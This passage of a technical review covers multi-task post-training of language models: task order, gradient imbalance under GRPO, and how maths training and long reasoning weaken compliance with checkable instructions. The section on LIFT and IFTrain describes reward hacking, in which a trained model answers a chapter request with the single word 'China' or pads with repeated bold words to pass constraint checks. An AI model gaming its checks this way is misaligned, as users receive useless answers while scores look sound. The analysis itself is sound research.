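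When the model was trained on one task after another, the order affected its scores. Qwen scored 47.9 on chat after chat training alone, but 41.0 if maths training followed and 38.3 if maths training came first. Cai and colleagues call the problem of learning chat after maths rigidity. Maths training usually lowers the entropy of the model's choice of next token, so later chat training has less variety to select from. With three stages, Qwen scored 59.9 on maths after training on chat, maths and then instruction following, but 0.9 after maths, chat and then instruction following.

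When maths training rewarded only correct answers, Qwen did well at first, but its maths score dropped sharply during later chat training. The score was more stable when the reward also depended on the answer putting its reasoning and response between fixed markers in the right order. The prompt template in these experiments already told the model to separate the two. A shared format may therefore have protected the maths skill, but giving every task the same format doesn't preserve any task's own convention.

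### A steady average over a damaged skill

Conflict between whole-model gradients is not a reliable warning. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell by almost 9 points after the maths stage, while the average hardly moved:

| Domain | After the maths stage | After all four stages |
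|---|---|---|
| Code | 50.69 | 50.47 |
| Maths | 66.49 | 57.66 |
| Question answering | 60.52 | 62.34 |
| Creative writing | 81.44 | 86.52 |
| Average | 64.79 | 64.25 |

In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the cosine similarity between the maths and question-answering gradients across the whole model stayed close to zero. Within individual modules, the two gradients consistently conflicted or consistently agreed, but these cosines were also small, and Ding and colleagues treat them only as a hint.

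Their explanation relies on curvature. If later training moves the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on maths (a measure of error, so higher is worse) changes by

$$\Delta L = \langle g, \delta\rangle + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} \bar H\, \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the maths loss at the end of the maths stage and $\bar H$ describes the average curvature along the move. Once a model has learned maths as well as it can, $g$ is close to zero, and so is its inner product with any other task's gradient. The harm then comes from the second term. Suppose the maths loss near its minimum is $50x^2 + 0.5y^2$. A move of 0.1 in $x$ raises it by 0.5, and the same move in $y$ raises it by only 0.005.

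Small changes in a few sensitive places could therefore cause most of the damage. Training on a single domain left 77% to 89% of parameters virtually unchanged, and the neurons that changed most were mostly different for each domain. But maths and question answering relied on many of the same active neurons. Ding and colleagues selected units that were active in both tasks, had changed a lot during question-answering training and had moved against the direction of maths training. Undoing the later changes in 9.8% of units recovered 57% of the maths score lost in that stage and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points, while undoing them in a smaller random selection recovered none of the lost maths score.

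A short round of extra maths training after the final stage worked better. It raised the maths score from 57.66 to 66.04, while the creative writing score fell by about half a point. The overall average reached 66.39, compared with 65.62 for mixing all four domains from the start, though each figure comes from a single training run. Choosing the right extra training requires knowing which abilities have declined.

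The loss of an instruction-specific constraint could be much harder to spot. If a compliance test covers 25 equally common constraints and a model's compliance with "no lists" falls from 90% to 10%, the test average drops by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.3 points on each of the other 24 constraints would cancel that drop.

Chat scores may be even less informative. Cai and colleagues print one answer from a model trained on all three tasks with modular surgery. Asked about actors who began on Broadway, the model gave a numbered list of ten with bullet points under each, followed by headed sections on the reasons for the selection, a conclusion and more names. Lists weren't forbidden, and one answer doesn't show how the model usually writes. But a model that wrote like this on every prompt could still have a good average chat score.

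### Tasks that get more than their share

Unequal gradients are common in reinforcement learning. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and sampled every task equally often. In one mixture, the squared length of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for MATH, a set of competition problems. In another, the squared length for basic arithmetic reached 33 times that for harder maths, so the arithmetic gradient was about 5.7 times as long. By the threshold above, a cosine of only −0.18 between those two gradients would be enough for a plain sum to worsen performance on the harder maths.

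Wu and colleagues found that longer gradients didn't mean faster learning, so learning speed doesn't justify this imbalance. Code had the longest gradients and some of the smallest gains in reward. Arithmetic kept its long gradients after it had almost stopped improving. When they sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, Qwen-7B's average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the mixed tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on maths. Differences in reward, advantage or text length didn't explain the imbalance.

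GRPO can also skew the mixture of tasks because unanimous groups produce no update. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of such groups differs widely between tasks. Suppose a batch has 50 prompts from each of two tasks, and 80% of the groups are unanimous for the first task but only 20% for the second. Then 10 prompts from the first task and 40 from the second produce updates, so the intended equal mixture becomes 20 to 80.

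The MT-GRPO method keeps sampling until each task has its intended share of useful prompts, or until it reaches a limit. It also gives more weight to tasks that score low or improve slowly. On nine variants of three puzzle types, its strongest setting raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and by 6 over DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward, without preserving the mix of tasks. Average accuracy fell as emphasis on the worst task increased. MT-GRPO balances whole tasks, each with its own reward, so it gives no separate weight to a "no lists" rule within the chat task.

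A third source of imbalance is that a model trained on its own outputs learns most readily from behaviour it already produces. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed this in a tiny model with two actions and two contexts that each reward a different action. Each context has its own parameter, and both share a third parameter that favours the same action in both contexts.

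Their model can represent list habits. Let $p_m$ be the chance of a list on maths prompts, where lists earn the reward, and $p_c$ the chance of no list on chat prompts, where plain text does. With $a = p_m(1-p_m)$ and $b = p_c(1-p_c)$, training on the raw rewards changes them at the rates

$$\frac{dp_m}{dt} = 2a^2 - ab, \qquad \frac{dp_c}{dt} = 2b^2 - ab$$

If $p_m$ is 0.5 and $p_c$ is 0.1, the rates are +0.103 and −0.006. The model becomes even less likely to avoid lists in chat, although every list-free chat reply earns a reward. Such replies are too rare to offset the effect of maths training on the shared parameter. Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples of both tasks would give rates of +0.025 and +0.117, because every chat example shows the right behaviour, however rarely the model produces it.

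GRPO reduces the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, $p_c$ would rise slightly if it started at 0.1, but would still fall if it started at 0.05. The setback is also temporary in this model. Once the policy has mastered maths, the maths gradient vanishes and chat starts to improve, and the only stable end point has both behaviours right. However, in simulations with eight contexts, Schaul and colleagues found that each pause in learning lasted exponentially longer than the one before, so a training run could easily end during one.

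### Evidence that reinforcement learning tasks coexist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths, science, logic and code, either all together or in stages, and compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
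|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Reinforcement learning on a single task raised accuracy on the other three by 2.3 points on average, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 5.1 points. The cosine similarity between the parameter changes for different tasks was around 0.00001 under reinforcement learning and around 0.1 under supervised fine-tuning. When copies of the model were trained on separate tasks and their parameter changes were added together, the combined model kept about 94% of the single-task performance with reinforcement learning and 65% with supervised fine-tuning.

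They attribute the difference partly to the way GRPO compares rollouts. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so any gradient component shared equally by every rollout cancels out. They also prove that the expected inner product between two tasks' GRPO gradients is limited by how much the gradients of individual rollouts vary within a group. That variation is small when the model samples its own outputs. However, the inner product would also be small if both updates were tiny, so the measured cosines are stronger evidence than the proof that the tasks don't conflict.

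*Transferability for General Reasoning* supports the same view for six reasoning domains. In its experiments, training on a mixture of all six gave better results in every domain than training on any single one. Training on maths was among the least helpful for the other domains.

These results can be partly reconciled with the damage that Ding and colleagues found. Both groups measured whole-model cosines near zero, but Ding's maths score still fell, so a near-zero cosine doesn't guarantee that a skill will be preserved. The type of task may also matter, since Zhu and colleagues' four tasks all reward correct reasoning and none requires the style of a chat reply. Task type can't be the whole explanation, because question answering also has checkable answers and still damaged maths in Ding's experiment. Ramesh and colleagues likewise saw models forget earlier puzzles when training moved from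 one puzzle type to the next.

The results may also differ because Zhu's model had smaller gains from maths training to lose. Question-answering training raised Ding's maths score from 43.19 to 55.31 when it began from the original model, but lowered it from 66.49 to 59.90 when it followed maths training. Zhu's model already scored 83.1% on its maths test, and reinforcement learning added only a few points that later stages could have erased. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

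A convention could also disappear with little effect on either measurement. If one module accounts for 1% of the squared length of each of two gradients, and the gradients point in exactly opposite directions in that module, the whole-model cosine falls by only 0.01. The tests that Zhu and colleagues used score only the answer to a problem, so a model that had stopped obeying "no lists" could have received the same score.

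## Mathematics training that weakens obedience to simple instructions

A test that scores both whether the answer is correct and whether the model followed the instruction would detect such a model. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built one called MathIF, described in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, which adds simple instructions to maths problems. They also trained several models on maths and measured compliance before and after. This comes close to measuring the loss directly, but it doesn't include how often the models show the requested behaviour without being asked.

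### How MathIF works

MathIF has 15 types of constraint on length, wording, format, and how an answer begins or ends. A prompt may require fewer than 500 words, an answer entirely in Chinese, no commas, or an exact closing phrase. A program can check each type of constraint. The 420 problems range from grade-school exercises to competition questions, and equal numbers have one, two, or three constraints.

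Hard accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model obeys every constraint. Soft accuracy gives partial credit, so an answer that obeys two constraints out of three scores 0 on the first measure and 0.67 on the second. The maths is marked separately. The table shows six of the 23 models, with scores in percent:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths, no constraints | Maths, with constraints |
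|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.4 | 45.0 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 35.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy of the 23 models, but it still broke at least one constraint on half the prompts. The models that were best at maths were also among the most compliant, so the table doesn't show that skill at maths reduces obedience. Because the models differ in size and training data, only a comparison of one model before and after maths training can isolate the effect of that training.

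### Compliance before and after training

Fu and colleagues started with about 40,000 maths problems from the DeepScaleR collection. For supervised fine-tuning, they used long solutions generated by a larger model, QwQ-32B. They discarded wrong answers and any reasoning over 8,192 tokens, which left 18,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. One variant added a bonus of 0.1 when the output contained the special markers that separate reasoning from the answer, regardless of whether it followed the user's instructions.

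They applied these methods to four base models, which had not been through the usual training to follow instructions. Each cell gives hard accuracy on MathIF, then the average score on five maths tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 1.2 | 16.0 / 13.6 | 9.3 / 18.9 | 9.8 / 20.7 |
| Supervised | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 8.1 / 29.1 |
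| Supervised, then GRPO | 7.9 / 12.5 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.6 / 40.7 |
| GRPO | 9.5 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.9 / 32.6 |
| GRPO with bonus | 11.0 / 11.2 | 14.5 / 24.8 | 7.6 / 24.0 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B shows the clearest loss. It obeyed every constraint on 67 of the 420 prompts before training, on 44 after GRPO and on 33 after supervised fine-tuning. After GRPO, the other three models obeyed every constraint on two, four and eight fewer prompts than before. All three results are declines, but each is weak evidence on its own because the standard error of such a difference is about eight prompts.

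Twelve of the 16 trained models ended with compliance rates between 7.1% and 8.6%. This may be the rate of accidental compliance, since a long answer satisfies "at least 100 words" even if the model ignores the instruction. If accidental compliance is about 8%, GRPO cut the instruction's effect on Qwen2.5-7B from about 8 percentage points to 2.5, a much larger relative loss than the drop in its overall compliance rate. Giving the models the same problems without the constraints, and checking how often their answers still meet them, would settle this.

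The bonus seems to have preserved most of Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with instructions, but that model also learned less maths. The bonus did not help the two maths-specialised models. Fu and colleagues observed that finished models without markers around their reasoning generally complied less than others of similar size, so a clear boundary between the reasoning and the answer may help.

Models that start out obedient have more to lose. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruction-trained models they came from, using IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check:

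| Starting model | Reasoning model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 | 57.1 |

All three reasoning models came from supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning can't explain these falls. Maths training with GRPO doesn't always reduce compliance, at least when the problems are easy. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the grade-school problems used in Echo Chamber, raised its IFEval score from 59.9% to 60.8%, or about five more prompts followed correctly.

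### Lost skill or a distant instruction

These declines could have two causes. Training may have changed the parameters so that the model is worse at following instructions. Or the model may still have the skill, but the instruction loses influence because the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning between the instruction and the answer. The second cause is easier to fix, because a developer can shorten the reasoning or repeat the instruction without retraining.

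Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well when their reasoning was longer. Problem difficulty could explain this correlation, because hard problems need more reasoning and may also distract from the instruction. Qwen3-32B obeyed every constraint on 73% of the grade-school problems but only 18% of those from the AIME competition.

A better test is to lengthen the reasoning on the same problems. Each time R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would have stopped reasoning, the researchers appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its soft accuracy on grade-school problems fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. The model's parameters didn't change, so lost skill can't explain that decline.

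Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3% in Qwen3-32B and from 17.1% to 21.7% in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Qwen3-32B could evidently follow some constraints that it otherwise missed. But in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, soft accuracy rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%. One would expect so small a gain if the model's ability to follow constraints is weak.

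Repeating the constraint emphasizes it as well as bringing it closer to the answer, and a control that repeats it at the start would separate the two effects. Repetition also lowered maths accuracy, from 70.0% to 63.8% in Qwen3-32B and from 51.9% to 30.0% in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B.

Limiting the length of rollouts during training is another option. Fu and colleagues continued GRPO on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits, and gave no reward to answers that ran over:

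| Longest rollout allowed | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The tightest limit gave the best compliance but the worst maths results. The differences in hard accuracy are small, however: the best and worst runs differ by only 20 prompts. Each run changed both the parameters and the length of the reasoning, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

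### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing one model's answers with and without reasoning holds its training constant. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *When Thinking Fails*, a study of 15 models, mostly by adding a request to think step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%.

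After reading the outputs, Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or when it added a helpful remark that broke one, such as a translation after an answer that had to be in a single foreign language.

They also looked at attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model writes the next one. Their measure averages the weight on the constraint's tokens, $C$, over all the tokens of the answer, $A$:

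$$\beta = \frac{1}{|A|\,|C|} \sum_{t \in A} \sum_{j \in C} a_{tj}$$

Here $a_{tj}$ is the weight on token $j$ when the model writes token $t$. In most cases $\beta$ was lower after reasoning, and on average it dropped more when reasoning had made compliance worse.

Some of that drop is automatic, because attention weights sum to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1%. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.2%, whether or not it was part of the constraint. The larger drop in the failures is better evidence that the constraint in particular lost attention, because the model also reasoned in the successes.

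Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance (−0.18 to 0.15 across models and tests). This counts against a simple version of the distance explanation, in which every extra token weakens the instruction further. The result is compatible with the "Wait" experiment if forcing a model to continue does harm that ordinary long reasoning doesn't.

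Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by using Alibaba's Qwen3 and Tencent's Hunyuan models, which have a built-in switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the request. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged.

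These averages are small because larger changes in both directions partly cancel out. In Qwen3, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning raised scores by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or planning across the whole answer, and lowered them by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, such as "no commas". Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same split then appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

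When he compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact-form rules shrank to about 2 points. This suggests that reasoning can also hurt compliance by making the final answer longer, which gives the model more chances to break a rule. The smallest Qwen3 model's answers were on average 67 words longer with reasoning. If each word had a 0.1% chance of adding a stray comma, lengthening an answer from 150 to 217 words would lower its chance of passing a no-comma rule from 86% to 80%.

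Reasoning can therefore reduce compliance without any change to the parameters, but the size of the drop varies widely between models. A drop of a few points, as in Qwen3, would explain little of the 12- to 23-point falls in the fine-tuned models above, though one as large as Llama-3-8B's would explain much more. Testing the fine-tuned models with reasoning switched off, before and after training, would show how much skill at following instructions they had lost.

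### Four remedies that leave the parameters alone

Li and colleagues tested four ways to recover compliance. They put worked examples in the prompt, had the model check and revise its answer, let the model decide whether to reason, or trained a separate classifier to decide for it. The table gives IFEval scores for three of the models:

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
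| No reasoning | 90.6 | 75.2 | 63.6 |
| Reasoning | 90.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| Worked examples | 89.3 | 36.8 | 63.4 |
| Check and revise | 92.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 |
| Model decides | 90.4 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Classifier decides | 90.4 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

The paper recommends the classifier as the most consistent method, but in ten of the 13 models with published scores, it did worse on IFEval than never reasoning at all. Checking and revising did better than never reasoning in several models, though it lowered most models' scores on a test with more complicated instructions. Switching off reasoning would also remove much of a model's ability to solve hard maths problems.

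### Putting the skill into the parameters

If weak skill is part of the problem, changing the parameters should help even when the model still reasons before it answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, tested this without further training. They took the difference between an instruction-trained model's parameters and those of its base model, and added a scaled version to a reasoning model. They first removed the parts of the difference that would have disturbed the markers around the reasoning. Results on MathIF, in percent:

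| Model | Obeys all constraints | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.8 | 41.0 | 19.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 | 53.8 | 12.6 |
| Merged model | 35.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |

The merged model gained 9 points in compliance without becoming worse at maths. This suggests that the reasoning model's parameters had been limiting its compliance, unless merging also shortened its reasoning. Merging may have added a skill that the reasoning model never had, rather than restored one that maths training had destroyed, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and not from the instruction-trained model in the table.

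Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models follow instructions better. They wrote prompts with one to five constraints and mixed in 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions to preserve the models' other abilities. A program checked constraints such as word frequency. They trained a small reward model to judge constraints that a program can't check, such as imitating an author's style.

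Ren and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of answers, one written with a given constraint in the prompt and one without it. They labelled the first as obeying the constraint and the second as breaking it, so they did not need a stronger model to judge the answers, though they did use GPT-4o to write constraints. The instruction effect compares the same two conditions. The second label is wrong when the model meets the constraint without being asked, so the method is least reliable for constraints that match what the model usually does.

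GRPO then rewarded each answer for the average degree to which it met its constraints, and each maths or science answer for being correct. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| FollowBench (instructions) | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| ComplexBench (instructions) | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 38.7 | 36.0 |
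| Average of six reasoning and knowledge tests | 52.0 | 52.0 |

Compliance rose by 5 to 10 points while the general average stayed the same, although both maths scores slipped. Training that rewards both abilities can therefore improve one with little loss in the other, so the trade-off isn't fixed. Ren and colleagues did not run MathIF, so their results don't show whether the model obeys constraints while it solves maths problems.

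They also didn't test the method without the maths and science problems, which may not have been essential. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone raised Command R7B's maths scores by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 to 4.3 on AIME 2024. Maths training can still make a model worse at following instructions, because it doesn't reward following them.

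### The cost of constraints, and newer models

Constraints can also make a model worse at the task itself, as the last two columns of the MathIF results show. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this with constraints that should have been easy. They took problems that a model had solved, described features of its solution, such as length or method, and posed each problem again with five of those features as requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 86.5%.

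Some of this loss comes from rewording. When Qi and colleagues only paraphrased the questions to make them as long as the constrained versions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 92.7%, so more than half of its 13.5-point loss appeared without any constraint. The constraints themselves also lowered accuracy. Attention to the constraints was higher in failed maths answers than in successful ones, on a measure that corrects for the constraints' share of the text. Too little attention to a constraint may lead the model to break it, but simply amplifying the instruction would be risky if too much attention causes maths errors.

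The newest model that Qi and colleagues tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Senthil Kumar's 2026 comparison also used models from 2025. The trade-off therefore still appears in studies from 2026, but they don't show whether models released that year still have it.

*ReasonIF* (2026) examines instructions about a model's reasoning, which the model could break even while its final answer obeys every rule. Compliance fell further as tasks became harder. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.11 to 0.27, so its reasoning still usually broke the instruction even after training aimed at the problem.

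## Training on constraints that a program can check

If maths training weakens compliance, the obvious remedy is to reward compliance directly, which is easy when a program can count the words or look for commas. Experiments show that this raises compliance, even with some constraints that the model never practised, but a model can also learn to satisfy the constraint and neglect the request. Nearly all of this evidence consists of compliance rates, with no baseline for how often the model meets the constraint without being asked, so it can't show directly whether the instruction effect rose.

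### IFEval and its ceiling

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, the source of several scores in the previous section. They wanted a test that needed neither human graders nor a second model, so they used only instructions that a program can check. They chose 25 types, including instructions about length, keywords, language, capital letters, punctuation and format. A prompt might require exactly three bullet points, a reply entirely in lower case, or a fixed closing phrase. Each of the 541 prompts combines a request with one to three such instructions.

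IFEval has a strict and a loose score. For the strict score, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also tries versions without asterisks, without the first line, without the last line, and with every combination of these changes. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the email fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The loose check can also be too lenient, because an answer slightly over its word limit may pass once the program has deleted a line.

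In late 2023, GPT-4 satisfied every instruction on 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80%, some with only 2 billion parameters. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 93.5% after reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, failing only about 35 prompts. The test can no longer separate the best models, because even small ones score this high.

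Some passes are also weak evidence that the instruction changed the response. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer is about a dozen words long. Almost any model would stay under the limit without being told to, so the instruction effect on that prompt is close to zero even if the model scores well.

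### Constraints kept out of training

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill of following constraints. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts, built on previously unreleased chatbot requests. A response may need to contain twice as many statements as questions, or words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

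The researchers also wrote 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain. They intended IFTrain and IFBench to be separate, but both published lists include placing a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other constraints are similar, such as one in IFTrain that requires a palindrome and one in IFBench that requires ten. Most, but not all, of the constraints in IFBench are therefore new to a model trained on IFTrain.

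Each training prompt combined a request from a public dataset with up to six randomly chosen constraints, excluding combinations that contradict each other. GRPO rewarded the model for each constraint it satisfied. Because the constraints are chosen at random, the request gives little hint of what they will be, so the model gains by reading them, as in the crossed mixture of maths and chat prompts.

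The main runs trained on IFTrain together with IFEval's own types. Scores are in percent:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

In percentage points, the models gained at least as much on the new constraints as on the practised ones, but they had more room to improve on the new ones. Training removed 59% of Tülu's failures on IFEval and 26% on IFBench. The figures for Qwen are similar. For OLMo 2, training removed about a third of the failures on each test. The skill carried over to new constraints, but only partly for two of the three models.

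More varied training prompts improved results. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Using a wider range of numbers in the constraints also helped. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range scored at least as well as the model trained on the test range alone.

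One possible reason is that a model trained on a narrow range of limits can satisfy all of them without using the number in the instruction. For example, a model that always writes 15 sentences satisfies every maximum from 20 to 40 but fails when the maximum is 5.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on IFBench when the researchers started from its base version and had it reason before answering, compared with 45.9% when they started from the instruction-trained version. They credit the reasoning, but the two runs also differed in their starting model. If they are right, reasoning can help models follow unfamiliar constraints when training rewards them for following constraints, although it often lowered compliance in models trained on other tasks.

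*To Mix or To Merge* studies multi-task training more directly. Its starting model scored 38.4% on IFBench. Separate training runs on maths, coding, science and agent tasks left that score between 39.5% and 40.8%. Constraint training raised it to 59.5%, and training on a mixture of all five domains raised it to 61.2%, so adding the other tasks didn't reduce compliance. Maths training alone didn't lower compliance either, although it had done so in Fu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B. That may be because this model had already had supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples, whereas theirs was an untuned base model.

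### A chapter one word long

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and read its outputs. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model's entire answer was "China". It received full marks because the program checks only how often words are repeated, not whether the answer is a chapter.

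GRPO strengthens such an answer quickly. A real chapter will almost certainly use "the" more than four times and fail the check. Suppose three rollouts in a group of four are real chapters and the fourth is the answer "China". The advantages are +1.73 for "China" and −0.58 for each chapter, the same as when one maths answer in four was right. The update makes the useless answer more likely and the real chapters less likely.

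Other constraints lead to padding. Pyatkin and colleagues print a prompt about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. Daily profit is highest, at 10,404 yuan, when the shop cuts the price by 19.6 yuan. The prompt also demands at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The model's response repeated the same six words in bold, which reaches 972 words after 162 repetitions, and contained no calculation.

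Answers like these two became common in Goldstein and colleagues' run. Over 390 training steps, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of the answers to their validation prompts had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

The training also worsens answers to prompts without such constraints. After Pyatkin and colleagues' training, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which consists of ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its score on grade-school maths fell by only about a point. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts without seeing the constraints, it preferred the answers the model wrote before training.

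Training a model to obey constraints can thus give it a new dominant habit, such as writing short answers, that can reduce the instruction effect while compliance stays high. Suppose each word a model writes has a 5% chance of being followed by a comma. An answer of 114 words then has a 0.3% chance of containing no commas, and an answer of 18 words has a 40% chance. If the model continues to obey "use no commas" 90% of the time, and its answers without the instruction shrink from 114 words to 18, the instruction effect falls from about 90 points to 50. Nobody has measured this, because the validation prompts all included constraints.

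### Rewarding the task as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a general reward model, which scores how good an answer is overall. Let $V$ be the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For a prompt with one constraint, a good answer that obeys it earns 2, a bad answer that obeys it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. The results for Tülu show a trade-off:

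| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With the reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality but removed about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. It also wouldn't have fixed the group with three chapters and one "China". "China" would get a reward of 0.5 and the chapters 0, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. The formula helps only when at least one rollout in the group both obeys the constraint and answers well.

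Goldstein and colleagues put the task into the constraints instead. Their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for documents on a given topic, usually with an outline. Some constraints are of the familiar kind, such as writing one section in German. Others specify what a section must discuss, and a language model judges whether it does. A one-word document earns almost nothing. The table compares the two training sets on Qwen2.5-7B, with scores in percent:

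| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
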